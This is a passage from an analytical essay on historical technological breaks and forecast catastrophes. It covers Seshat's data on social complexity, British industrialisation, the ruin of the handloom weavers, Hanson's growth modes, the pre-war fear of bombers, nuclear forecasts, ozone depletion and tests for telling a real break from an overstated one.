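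Turchin and colleagues measured complexity in three ways: a society's size, the number of levels in its hierarchies, and how specialised its government was. They then looked for the factors that best predicted complexity a century later, after allowing for how complex the society already was. They tried more than 100,000 combinations of 17 candidate factors, with a penalty for each extra factor so that a model could not rank highest just by including them all.

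The strongest predictor was the joint spread of iron and cavalry. The productivity of farming, the number of years since a region had adopted it and the range of military technology in use also helped. Irrigation, markets, public works and belief in gods who punish wrongdoing had weak effects or none. For size, the best model was:

size next century = −0.24 + 1.2 × size − 0.04 × size² + 0.10 × farm productivity + 0.00002 × years of farming + 0.16 × iron and cavalry

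One unit of size means a tenfold increase in population, territory and the largest settlement. When iron and cavalry both arrive, the variable for these technologies rises from 0 to 2, which adds 0.32 to size a century later. All three measures roughly double, since 10^0.32 is about 2.1. An extra thousand years of farming adds only 0.02, or about 5 per cent. These gains build up over several centuries until size levels off.

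The history fits this slow pace. Empires of more than three million square kilometres appeared three or four centuries after cavalry did. States of at least 100,000 square kilometres most often appeared about two thousand years after farming. Farming was not sufficient to produce states of this size, since none had appeared by 1500 CE in 23 per cent of the regions where farming was common by 500 BCE.

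Turchin and colleagues point out that stateless people on the steppes north of the Black and Caspian Seas invented mounted warfare. This is evidence against the objection that large states cause military innovation rather than the reverse. A companion study, *Rise of the war machines*, also found that a state's population, territory and style of government played no major role in the spread of military technology.

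Turchin and colleagues use the range of weapons and armour to estimate how intense warfare was, because people pay for armour when their neighbours threaten them. Their result is therefore clearer evidence that war helped create large states than that any particular weapon did.

The dataset also has weaknesses. Its century-long steps cannot show whether a change took ten years or ninety, and researchers had to estimate many missing values statistically. In 2021 Whitehouse, Turchin and their co-authors retracted an earlier *Nature* paper that had used Seshat to study religion, after Beheim and colleagues showed that its main result depended on treating missing evidence of a belief as evidence that nobody held it. The 2022 study handles gaps more carefully, but its sample still leaves out important fishing societies, such as those of North America's north-west coast, which developed elaborate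 hierarchies without crops. These are the cases most likely to show that complexity can grow without farming.

Independent checks are also scarce. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of the field that applies mathematical models to history, found eight quantitative studies of how social complexity evolved. Six of them use Seshat, so they may share its errors.

### The size of the industrial break

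The evidence for a sudden break is much better for industry than for farming. *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* (Muehlhauser, 2017) compares six measures of well-being and power from 1000 BCE to 2000 CE: life expectancy, income per head, extreme poverty, energy use, military capacity and the share of people living in democracies. All six improve sharply soon after 1800. Average life expectancy probably varied by about five years in all the centuries before industry, but by 2000 it had risen by about 36 years. World income per head stayed between roughly $90 and $200 a year until 1800, in 1990 prices, then reached $679 by 1900 and $6,539 by 2000.

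No other event in recorded history changed these curves nearly as much. Muehlhauser estimates that the Black Death killed about 9.7 per cent of the world's population and Genghis Khan's conquests about 9.5 per cent, yet neither had a lasting effect on the curves. The First World War and the influenza that followed it together killed about 4.1 per cent. He would begin to worry seriously about a lasting reversal at around four times that loss, which he rounds to 15 per cent. This matches Bostrom's threshold for devastation, though Muehlhauser calls his choice somewhat arbitrary.

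Some of the flatness before 1800 comes from how he drew the charts. He had no worldwide data on life expectancy or poverty for most of the period, so he used a slowly rising line to represent what historians believe. The figures for energy and military capacity cover only the leading regions of the East and West. He also found no long-run data on happiness or trust between people. Filling these gaps seems unlikely to erase a thirtyfold rise in income, but the charts could be missing smaller reversals before 1800.

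For convenience, Muehlhauser treats the Industrial Revolution as the main cause of the change, but he says this is "quite plausibly wrong". The dates are some reason for caution, because more than nine-tenths of the rise in income per head came after 1900, when Britain had already been industrialising for well over a century.

### Growth in Britain

Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley sharply lowered the estimates of British productivity growth in the early nineteenth century, when economic historians had thought it surged. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) later put the growth of the whole economy at 0.6 per cent a year from 1760 to 1780, 1.7 per cent from 1780 to 1831 and 2.4 per cent from 1831 to 1873. At these rates, the economy would double in about 116, 41 and 29 years.

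Much of this growth came from having more workers. Crafts's figures imply that output per worker rose by only about 0.4 per cent a year between 1780 and 1831, or 12 per cent over a working life of thirty years. After 1831, it would have risen by about 40 per cent over the same length of time. Ordinary people may have noticed even less improvement. According to LSE (2022), a measure of welfare that also allows for longer working hours and greater inequality improved by a fifth less than GDP per head between 1760 and 1850.

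Steam cannot explain the early growth. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but steam did not supply as much power as water until 1830, when each provided about 160,000 horsepower. Crafts estimated how much steam added to the growth of output per worker:

| Period | Steam's contribution, percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
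| 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.21 |

He reached these figures by adding the effect of having more engines to the effect of cheaper power. Between 1850 and 1870, for example, steam power per worker grew by 5.2 per cent a year, and income from the engines made up about 1.2 per cent of national income. Multiplying the two gives 0.06 percentage points. Cheaper power adds another 0.06, and a similar calculation for the railways gives 0.26, for a total of 0.38.

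The delay occurred because early steam engines used so much coal. Watt's low-pressure engine burned about 12.5 pounds of coal to do work that later high-pressure engines did with 5. High pressure required stronger boilers, and the type that made it economical in textile mills appeared only in the early 1840s. Steam therefore had its greatest effect about a hundred years after Watt's invention, as Crafts (2004) concludes in the published version of the paper.

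Crafts leaves out indirect benefits, such as the growth of industrial towns around better engines. These were probably larger after 1850, so including them would make steam's effect look later still. Unlike Fogel's study of the railroads, his method also doesn't estimate what people would have built without steam. Even so, in the thirty years to 1830, steam directly added less than 1 per cent to output per worker. The cotton industry had already begun to rise using machines designed for other sources of power.

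Britain's institutions had several generations to adjust. The country kept the same monarchy, Parliament and established Church from 1760 to 1850, though Parliament reformed its elections and the towns changed enormously. This was a transformation by the definition used here.

### The handloom weavers

A way of life can end even while the society around it grows richer. The cotton weavers of northern England are the best-known case. They worked at home on handlooms, using yarn that a manufacturer supplied, and earned a fixed amount for each piece of cloth. *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen, 2017) traces their rise and fall.

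There were about 37,000 of these weavers in 1780. Spinning mills then produced so much cheap yarn that more weavers were needed, and by 1792 there were 95,000. For about twenty years from the late 1790s, they earned much more than building labourers. Their number peaked at 240,000 in 1820.

Edmund Cartwright patented a power loom in 1785, but early versions worked poorly. Between about 1815 and 1845, the share of cotton cloth woven on power looms rose from 5 to 95 per cent. Handloom weavers' wages collapsed in the 1820s, and most of their jobs disappeared in the 1830s and 1840s.

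Allen's formula for a weaver's income shows why wages could fall so fast:

weekly income = (price of a piece − cost of yarn − manufacturer's costs and profit) × pieces woven per week

Suppose a piece of cloth sells for 20 shillings, the yarn costs 10 and the manufacturer takes 4. That leaves 6 shillings for the weaver, who earns 12 a week by weaving two pieces. If power looms push the price down 15 per cent, to 17 shillings, and the other costs stay the same, the family's income halves to 6 shillings a week. Weaving faster would help, but a skilled weaver was already near the limit of what a person could do by hand.

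Allen argues that the weavers' prosperity helped to cause their ruin. Their high wages made it profitable to use a fairly crude power loom. If weavers had earned less, an inventor would have needed a better machine before anyone bought it. The women who spun yarn at home had already lost their work in the same way. Their wages had risen by the end of the seventeenth century, which made it worth developing the machines that replaced them.

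The handloom was thousands of years old, but the weavers' trade had grown more than sixfold in the forty years before 1820 because of other new machines. Its collapse ended a boom that industry had created as well as the older craft, so the common account of the death of an ancient craft is only partly right. The weavers were also an occupational group within British society, with no separate political order to lose.

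Still, the loss was fast, nearly complete and permanent, and the power loom was its immediate cause. As *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024) points out, the long-run rise in living standards hides what happened to several hundred thousand skilled workers within a few decades. Wages were better in the 1850s, but that did little for workers who had lost their livelihoods in the 1820s.

### Hanson's growth modes

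The economist Robin Hanson offers a way to see farming and industry as two breaks of the same kind. Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, describes two million years of human history as three periods of steady growth, each over a hundred times faster than the last:

| Mode of growth | Time for the world economy to double | Date it became dominant |
|---|---|---|
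| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4850 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

In this model, a faster-growing part of the economy can exist for a long time before it noticeably affects the total. If a new sector starts at a thousandth of the size of the old one and doubles every 15 years, while the old one doubles every 860 years, the new sector takes about 150 years to catch up. Total growth then seems to accelerate suddenly, though the new sector has been growing at the same rate throughout.

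Hanson combines the old and new modes, x and y, with a formula that allows a sharp or a gradual change:

total = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, the total is a simple sum. When a is large, the total follows whichever mode is bigger, so growth switches abruptly. When a is close to zero, the change is very gradual. His best estimates are 2.4 for farming and 0.094 for industry, which makes farming the sharper break. He suggests that farmers and hunters competed for the same land, while industry and farming helped each other. But even the change to farming was too slow for anyone alive to have noticed, since an economy that doubles every 909 years grows by about 2 per cent in thirty years.

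The results depend heavily on the formula. When Hanson used a simple sum, he needed four modes instead of three. In that version, industry doubled output every 15 years and became dominant in 1903. He also extrapolated from the past changes to suggest that the economy might start doubling every few weeks within the next century. Because there were so few earlier changes to extrapolate from, this is closer to speculation than to a forecast.

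The early data are a more basic problem. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) examined economists' estimates of growth before modern times and called them "mostly extremely unreliable". He was mainly criticizing a different theory, that growth has accelerated smoothly as the world economy has become larger. The economist Michael Kremer had supported that theory with population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE, which Garfinkel traced to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

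This criticism also applies to Hanson, whose data come from the economist Brad De Long. De Long used the same population estimates as Kremer for the farming era and calculated output from them. The figure of 909 years is therefore much less certain than it looks. Muehlhauser also took his income figures from De Long, so the two accounts are not independent evidence of how flat the world economy was before 1800.

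Errors in old population figures can greatly change estimates of growth. Suppose a population seems to have doubled between 1 and 1500 CE, but the true starting number was 50% higher than the estimate. The population would have grown by only a third, and its doubling time would have been about 3,600 years instead of 1,500.

Garfinkel accepts that growth accelerated around the Industrial Revolution, and thinks this may have been a one-off change. David Roodman, who has built a statistical model of smooth acceleration, agreed in a reply to Garfinkel's post that growth may have sped up in separate episodes. The world economy was larger by 1820 than he could easily explain with his model. He was also interested in radiocarbon evidence that farming had accelerated population growth separately in different regions. If this evidence is right, the single farming revolution in Hanson's table is an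 average of many local ones.

### Ten thousand years and one lifetime

Whether these changes look abrupt depends on how many years the chart covers. On a chart 30 centimetres wide that covers ten thousand years, the two thousand years that often separated farming from the first large state take up six centimetres. The ninety years of British history from 1760 to 1850 take up less than three millimetres, so industrialization looks abrupt.

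The fourth premise requires a change faster than the society can adapt, and societies adapt over years and generations. Britain industrialised over ninety years, which gave it time to build towns, reform Parliament and train engineers. The Tokugawa government in Japan faced the results of that process when Perry's steamships arrived, and it had only fifteen years before it fell. The ruin of the handloom weavers would be less than a millimetre wide on the chart, but a weaver who was 20 in 1815, when handlooms still made nearly all of Britain's cotton cloth, was 50 by the time they made almost none.

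## Predicted catastrophes: the bomber, the atomic bomb and ozone loss

Anyone who explains the fall of the Tokugawa or the ruin of the handloom weavers knows how the story ended, which makes it easy to choose causes that fit. People who predict a catastrophe do not know the outcome, so their forecasts are a harder test of whether anyone can recognise a society-ending technology. Three such forecasts are specific enough to check. In the 1930s many Europeans expected bombers to end their civilisation. After 1945 many scientists expected a nuclear war. In 1974 two chemists warned that the gas in spray cans would damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. None of these catastrophes has happened, but the reasons differ.

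### "The bomber will always get through"

The Italian general Giulio Douhet gave one of the fullest statements of the theory behind the fear of bombers in *The Command of the Air*, written in 1921. He argued that defenders could not count on finding an attacking force in the sky. They would also have to guard every possible target with a force as large as the attacker's, so a country with twenty cities would need twenty times as many aircraft as the attacker. He considered anti-aircraft guns a waste of resources and thought the only sensible policy was to accept the enemy's blows and strike harder.

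Douhet expected such a war to be short. He imagined 20 tons of explosive, incendiary and gas bombs wrecking a city centre within minutes, and as many as fifty cities suffering this in a day. People would flee to the countryside, public services would stop, and a "complete breakdown of the social structure" would follow. The population would then force its government to make peace, perhaps before the army and navy had time to mobilise. His evidence for mass panic was weak. He cited a funeral in Brescia for the victims of an earlier raid, where mourners panicked because one of them mistook a bird for an aeroplane.

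The best-known warning came from Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, in a speech to the House of Commons, *A Fear for the Future* (1932). He said that "the bomber will always get through" and that nothing on earth could protect the man in the street. Bombers would fly at 20,000 feet or higher, he argued, so a city's defenders would have to search tens or hundreds of cubic miles of air, often in cloud. He warned that an enemy could bomb any town within range in the first five minutes of a war. Baldwin wanted to abolish air forces if possible, but pointed out that airliners could carry bombs too. He ended by predicting that European civilisation would be "wiped out" in the next war, mainly by air power.

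British officials turned this fear into casualty estimates. *The Expected Attack*, a chapter in Richard Titmuss's 1950 official history of wartime social policy, describes how they did so. German aircraft had dropped about 300 tons of bombs on Britain in the First World War, causing 4,820 casualties, or 16 per ton. The aeroplane raids on London caused many more casualties per ton, about 52 by night and 121 by day. In 1924, based on only eighteen raids, the Air Staff settled on 50 per ton for crowded cities. It assumed that a third of the casualties would die.

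By 1937 most senior civil officials no longer knew where the figure of 50 casualties per ton had come from, according to Titmuss's next chapter, *The Expected Consequences*, but they kept multiplying it by ever larger estimates of the tonnage the German air force could drop. That year the Committee of Imperial Defence assumed an attack lasting sixty days, with 600,000 people killed and 1.2 million injured. At 50 per ton, 1.8 million casualties imply 36,000 tons of bombs, or 600 tons a day. The Home Office expected to bury people in mass graves, because coffins would have taken 20 million square feet of timber a month. In April 1939 the Ministry of Health issued a million burial forms to local authorities.

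The actual toll was about a tenth of the forecast and took more than five years to reach. In *Arithmetic of Stress*, Titmuss compares what officials and doctors had expected with what happened:

| | Forecast before the war | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian deaths | 600,000 in 60 days | About 60,000 in the whole war |
| Casualties per ton of bombs | 50 to 72 | 15 to 20 in large cities |
| Bombs on London | About 10,000 tons in two weeks | Less than 10,000 tons from piloted aircraft in the whole war |
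| Houses destroyed | At least 500,000 in a year | 222,000 in the whole war |

About 71,000 tons of bombs fell on Britain in all, roughly twice what the 1937 figures imply, so a shortage of bombs does not explain the low death toll. At 50 casualties per ton, that tonnage would have killed or injured more than 3.5 million people, but the actual number was about 295,000.

Each ton of bombs also hurt fewer people and damaged more houses than the planners had expected. For every civilian killed, 35 lost the use of their homes, at least for a time. By June 1941 about 2.25 million people had been homeless at some point. This surprised the authorities, who had prepared for deaths and panic.

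### Accuracy, defence and morale

The Air Ministry assumed that a squadron of 27 aircraft could put 40 tons of bombs into a square with quarter-mile sides from 20,000 feet. British crews later fell far short of this accuracy. War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives* describes the Butt Report of August 1941, which used photographs to check night raids by British bombers. Of the aircraft that had supposedly attacked their targets, only one in three had come within five miles of them, and over the industrial Ruhr only one in ten had. German crews, guided by radio beams, sometimes did better, but many of their bombs still fell on open ground.

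Baldwin's argument about defence depended on fighters having to search the sky for bombers. In February 1935 British scientists showed that radio waves could detect an aircraft miles away, and by 1939 Britain had a chain of radar stations, so fighter pilots could be told where to look. In 1936, when Baldwin was prime minister again, an MP asked him whether new methods of defence had proved his warning wrong. Hansard's *Air Defence* records his reply that there had been "valuable progress", which he could not describe in public. Fighters shot down so many bombers in daylight that both Britain and Germany turned mainly to night raids. Most night bombers did get through, as Baldwin had predicted, but in the dark their crews struggled to hit anything smaller than a city.

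Forecasts of panic were even less accurate. In 1938 a group of leading London psychiatrists suggested that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one. On the government's figures, this meant three to four million cases of panic, hysteria and other neurotic conditions within six months. The police asked for 17,000 soldiers to control the crowds leaving London. Yet in *Argument of Strain* Titmuss reports that the raids of 1940 and 1941 did not increase the number of patients with neurotic illness at hospitals and clinics. Suicides fell, and drunkenness fell by more than half. Even in November 1940, six in ten Londoners were sleeping in their own homes.

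Titmuss thinks people coped partly because they knew they could leave. Evacuation was voluntary and anyone could shelter in the Underground stations, but most people did neither. In several cities thousands walked out to the country each night, which alarmed officials. But investigators found that these people missed no more work than those who stayed at home, unless bombs had seriously damaged their houses.

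Hospital figures may understate the strain on civilians. In *Civilian Morale During the Second World War*, Durodie, Jones and colleagues also find little evidence that admissions for mental illness rose markedly, but they point out that civilians had little to gain from going to hospital. Some distress may have appeared as stomach trouble or exhaustion instead. Croft (2016) argues that official health and pension policies helped create the story that the war caused few psychological disorders. These are good reasons to doubt that civilians were unharmed, but the forecast of social collapse was still wrong, since people kept working and the government kept functioning.

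Baldwin was also too pessimistic about restraint. He expected any country facing defeat to break its promise not to use gas. Britain made millions of gas masks, but neither Germany nor Britain dropped gas on the other's cities, even when Germany was losing.

The fear of bombing was less mistaken for Europe as a whole. Over 600,000 civilians died in air attacks across the continent between 1939 and 1945, as Dickinson (2019) notes in a review of Richard Overy's *The Bombing War*. The forecast had been for about that many deaths in Britain alone within sixty days. A series of raids on Hamburg in July 1943 killed some 35,000 people or more, yet the German state kept fighting until armies overran it. Douhet's English translator thought the fall of Poland, France and other countries in 1939–41 had confirmed the theory, but German armies had also invaded those countries.

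### Forecasts from the makers of the bomb

On 6 August 1945 one atomic bomb killed at least as many people in Hiroshima as German air attacks had killed in Britain during the whole war. It was so much more powerful than earlier bombs that an air force no longer needed great accuracy or hundreds of aircraft to destroy a city, which made the old fear of the bomber much more reasonable.

Some of the earliest nuclear forecasts came from scientists who had worked on the bomb. In June 1945 a committee in Chicago under the physicist James Franck advised the American government not to use it on Japan without warning. The Franck Report argued that secrecy would protect the American lead for only a few years. It estimated that other countries might need three or four years to overcome that head start and eight to ten to draw level. It also predicted an arms race as soon as the United States revealed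 the weapon. Bostrom notes that Szilard wanted a demonstration over an unpopulated area and that the government rejected the idea.

These forecasts held up well. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, a little over four years later. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years. The Soviets tested a two-stage hydrogen bomb in 1955, three years after the United States, though they still had far fewer weapons.

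Scientists were less successful at predicting politics. *One World or None*, a 1946 collection sponsored by the Federation of American Scientists, included essays by Albert Einstein, Robert Oppenheimer and Szilard. In it, Frederick Seitz and Hans Bethe estimated that a determined country could build a bomb in about five years, which was again close. The physicist Edward Condon warned that saboteurs could hide one in any room with space for a filing cabinet. The book's main message was that countries had to place atomic energy under international control or face destruction. The United States proposed such control in 1946, but it and the Soviet Union never agreed on terms. Eighty years later, no international authority controls nuclear weapons, but there has been no nuclear war, and nobody is known to have smuggled a bomb into a city.

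In December 1960 the British novelist and former scientist C. P. Snow told an audience of American scientists that if the arms race continued and spread to other countries, some of the bombs would go off within ten years at most. He called this a certainty. China tested a bomb in 1964, as he had expected, but no nuclear attack or accidental nuclear explosion occurred within the ten years.

The American and Soviet arsenals together kept growing until the 1980s, despite a partial ban on testing in 1963 and a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968, so it is too generous to Snow to say that governments restrained the race. The 1968 treaty probably did more to prevent the spread that John F. Kennedy feared in 1963, when he said that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Only nine have it today.

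### Deterrence, war-weariness or luck

The political scientist Robert Jervis attributes the peace between the superpowers mainly to the atomic bomb. In *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989), he argues that earlier armies had to win a war before they could destroy the enemy's society. Once both superpowers had nuclear forces that could survive an attack, even the losing side could destroy the winner's society. Leaders therefore had strong reasons to avoid crises and to leave each other's most important interests alone. On this view, the bomb deeply changed world politics but helped to preserve the states that owned it.

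John Mueller argued in a 1988 article, *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons*, that the bomb was not needed to keep the peace. The United States and the Soviet Union had just fought the most destructive war in history and were fairly content with what they had gained from it. The prospect of another such war, fought with tanks and ordinary bombs, would have been frightening enough to deter them. Mueller compared conventional and nuclear war to jumping from a fifth-floor and a fiftieth-floor window. The higher jump is worse, but someone who enjoys life will avoid both.

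Jervis answered Mueller in the same journal. He argued that leaders had often started conventional wars because they expected to win with few losses, and that the memory of the First World War had not prevented the Second. He added that a nuclear war would destroy both sides so quickly that neither could hope to recover from early mistakes. His argument seems stronger for crises, since fear of nuclear war clearly influenced Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev in 1962. Mueller's is stronger for the first years after 1945, when the Soviet Union had no bomb and the United States had few, yet neither government wanted another war.

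Neither account explains the accidents. In January 1961 an American B-52 broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One went through most of the steps needed to explode, and a government safety engineer later concluded that a single switch had prevented the explosion. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges around a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, its exhausted captain wanted to fire, and Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be on board, calmed him down. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm.

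*Too Close for Comfort* (2014), a report from the British policy institute Chatham House, describes 13 cases of near nuclear use. How much luck this implies depends on how close each one came. If every case had a 1 per cent chance of ending in a nuclear attack, there was a 12 per cent chance that at least one would. If each had a 10 per cent chance, the overall chance was 75 per cent. Nobody can choose between these figures with much confidence. Petrov's superiors might have recognised the false alarm if he had passed it on, and witnesses disagree about what happened on Arkhipov's submarine. But Arkhipov's presence on board seems to have been luck rather than a result of deterrence.

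Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020) that if mutual vulnerability were as secure as Jervis thought, nuclear states should have stopped competing for allies, territory and better weapons. States kept competing, which Lieber and Press consider rational because a force that can survive an attack today may be vulnerable tomorrow. In an earlier article they estimated that an American submarine-launched warhead had a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened missile silo in 1985 and an 80 per cent chance by 2017. If two warheads were aimed at each silo and succeeded or failed independently, 83 per cent of silos would have survived in 1985 and only 4 per cent in 2017. Submarines at sea and mobile missiles are harder to find, so these figures do not mean that a country could safely strike first, but they do suggest that the peace Jervis described depends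 on technology that keeps changing.

The world's nuclear arsenals have shrunk from a peak of about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s to roughly 12,000 in 2026. Russia and the United States own nearly 90% of them. The number available for use is no longer falling as it did after the Cold War, and China has been expanding its arsenal quickly. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026 with no replacement ready. The danger that Franck and Snow described therefore remains.

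No state has so far lost its political order to nuclear attack. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 without one, and the nearly 30,000 warheads it still had did not prevent the breakup.

### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, seemed to be one of the safest inventions of the twentieth century. Chemists developed them in the late 1920s to replace poisonous and flammable gases in refrigerators. CFCs do not burn and seldom react with other chemicals. Manufacturers later used them in spray cans and foam.

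In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, pointed out in *Nature* that this stability was the problem. Nothing near the ground breaks CFCs down, so they drift up into the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light there splits them and releases chlorine atoms, which attack ozone in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can react with ozone again. One atom may destroy about 100,000 molecules of ozone before another reaction removes it. Because common CFCs last roughly 50 to 100 years in the atmosphere, the damage would continue long after people stopped using them.

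Manufacturers objected that this was an untested theory, and estimates of the eventual ozone loss changed a great deal. The American National Academy of Sciences put it at about 7 per cent in 1976, over 16 per cent in 1979 and only 2 to 4 per cent in 1984. A government waiting for the estimates to settle might have concluded that the danger was fading. In May 1985, Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone over their Antarctic station each October had fallen by about a third since the 1960s. None of the models had predicted this loss, because they left out its cause, the reaction of chlorine on the surface of ice clouds.

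In 1987 American research aircraft flew into the ozone hole and found that ozone fell sharply where chlorine monoxide, the ClO in the equations, rose. Molina and Rowland were therefore right about the mechanism, although nobody had foreseen where the worst damage would appear first.

Governments had already begun to act. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. In September 1987, before scientists had fully analysed the aircraft results, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments required a complete phase-out and created a fund to help poorer countries pay for substitutes. Every country in the United Nations eventually joined. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs and could sell the replacements, which made agreement much easier than it has been for nuclear weapons.

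In *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* (2009), Paul Newman and colleagues estimated what the Montreal Protocol had prevented. They modelled an atmosphere in which CFC production kept growing by 3 per cent a year. In the model, the world had lost 17 per cent of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065. Summer sunlight in the northern middle latitudes became more than twice as effective at burning skin.

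This is a removal test like Fogel's study of the railroads, and it has a similar weakness. It assumes that people would have kept making more CFCs for decades as the ozone disappeared, when they would probably have acted eventually, after more damage. The model is therefore better evidence of what the chemistry could do than of what would have happened. A later study by Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues (2015) needs less guesswork. It estimates that without the treaty the Antarctic ozone hole would have been about 40 per cent larger by 2013.

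Even severe ozone loss might not have destroyed a society by the definition used here, since the harm to skin, eyes and crops would have grown over decades. It would still have done serious and lasting damage to nearly every society at once.

Luck also limited the damage to the ozone layer. Bromine destroys ozone far more effectively than the chlorine in CFCs. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, said in his Nobel lecture that industry might have developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs. He thought an ozone hole would then have opened everywhere, in every season, during the 1970s, before scientists knew enough to explain it.

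### How to tell a false alarm from an escape

A predicted catastrophe that does not happen looks much the same whether the forecast was wrong, people prevented the disaster, or they were lucky. To tell these apart, a historian has to examine the steps that were supposed to lead to the harm.

The best evidence that an alarm was false is that the supposed cause occurred and the predicted effect did not follow. British planners forecast how much harm each ton of bombs would do, but each ton that fell did much less. Precautions such as shelters, evacuation and radar explain part of the difference. The Ministry of Home Security estimated that in several London boroughs, fuller use of nearby shelters would have halved deaths and serious injuries from one common size of bomb. But even if Britain's precautions together saved as many lives as the raids took, the toll without them would have been about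 120,000, a fifth of the forecast.

Evidence can show that action averted a danger. With ozone, scientists confirmed the mechanism by measurement, and the damage had already begun. People then cut CFC emissions, and the damage began to ease. Chlorine from these chemicals peaked in the atmosphere in the 1990s and has been declining slowly since. In a 2022 international assessment, scientists projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. When monitoring showed that one CFC was declining more slowly than expected, researchers traced much of the excess to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese government intervened. If ozone had recovered while chlorine kept rising, Molina and Rowland would have been wrong.

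Luck is the hardest to establish, because history ran only once. The evidence has to come from near misses: how many safeguards had failed, whether the last one worked as designed, and whether a different person on duty might have acted differently. The accident in North Carolina shows a thin margin of safety as well as luck, since the last switch was at least part of the design. The long peace adds little evidence, because even if the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent a year since the first Soviet test in 1949, there would still have been a 46 per cent chance of avoiding one until now.

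The nuclear case probably combines all three explanations. Snow's certainty was a false alarm. Treaties and safer weapons reduced the danger, and luck seems to have mattered on at least a few occasions.

### The forecasts people remember

Nobody has a complete list of old predictions of doom, so the apparent failure of nearly all of them is a weak reason to dismiss the next one. People tend to repeat a forecast because it was dramatic, came from someone famous or turned out to be embarrassingly wrong. Baldwin's sentence about the bomber, for example, is still famous, while the Franck Report's sober estimate of three or four years is known mainly to specialists.

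A successful warning also removes the evidence that it was right. If 80 of 100 warnings are mistaken and people prevent 15 of the 20 real dangers, only five disasters occur. Someone who looked only at the outcomes would conclude that 95 of the warnings were false, rather than 80. Similarly, if people remember "this will happen unless we act" as "this will happen", preventing the disaster makes the forecaster look foolish.

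A fairer method is to collect forecasts before anyone knows the results. The psychologist Philip Tetlock did this for political and economic questions, asking 284 experts for tens of thousands of predictions from the 1980s onward. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) he reported that they did little better than simple rules such as assuming that nothing would change. This is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of any kind, but it is weaker evidence about predictions of catastrophe. Catastrophes are so rare that a forecaster who always answered "no" would score well until one happened.

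Experts have also wrongly dismissed inventions that later worked, as Rutherford did with atomic power. Admiral William Leahy, senior military adviser to Roosevelt and then Harry Truman, told Truman in 1945 that the atomic bomb would never go off, and said he spoke as an expert in explosives. That December Vannevar Bush, who had overseen American wartime research, told a Senate committee that an accurate rocket carrying an atomic bomb between continents would be impossible for many years. The Soviet Union flew an intercontinental missile in August 1957. These mistakes are as selective a sample as the failed prophecies of doom, because people rarely record which experts correctly dismissed an invention.

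## Tests that separate a real break from an overstated one

People remember inventions and forecasts selectively, so famous examples can support almost any view of what a discovery can do. Asking the same questions about every case leaves less room to choose the evidence. Six tests apply to past cases, and three more to claims about the future.

Comparison and removal help to establish whether the technology caused the change. Breadth, size, speed and irreversibility concern whether the change was a real break in the society's course. A society can go through a real break that the technology did not cause, as the Bronze Age palace kingdoms probably did.

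### Tests of cause

The comparison test sets places that had the technology against otherwise similar places that did not. A technology passes if the places with it changed much more. It fails if the places with it kept their old order, or if the places without it changed just as much.

Suppose 12 of 20 kingdoms that adopt a new weapon fall within fifty years, and so do 10 of 20 similar kingdoms without it. With so few kingdoms, a difference of two could easily be chance. A historian who looked only at the kingdoms with the weapon might blame it for their fall.

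The historian has to sort societies by whether the technology affected them, not by whether they owned it. The Moriori had no guns, but invaders with guns ended their independence. Listing them as a society without guns would make their destruction look like evidence that guns made no difference. The test is also impossible when a technology affects the whole world at once, as nuclear weapons do, because there is no unaffected society to compare.

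The removal test, which Fogel applied to the railroads, measures how much of the change would have happened anyway:

share due to the technology = 1 − (change without it / actual change)

A technology passes if, without it, most of the change would not have happened or would have come at least a generation later, and it fails if most of the change would have happened on time anyway.

The shares of deaths that removing each cause would prevent can add up to more than 100 per cent. Suppose, for illustration, that New Zealand's wars killed 20,000 people when both muskets and potatoes were available, and would have killed 6,000 if either had been missing. Removing the muskets would prevent 70 per cent of the deaths, and so would removing the potatoes. Both shares are correct because most of the deaths required both muskets and potatoes. A technology can therefore pass the removal test without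 being the only cause.

### Tests of the break

A change passes the breadth test if it alters at least three of five things: population, livelihood, political authority, the use of force, and belief or law. The threshold of three is arbitrary, but setting it in advance prevents anyone from adjusting it to suit a favourite case. Measures that rise and fall together should count once. Total output, for example, usually grows with population.

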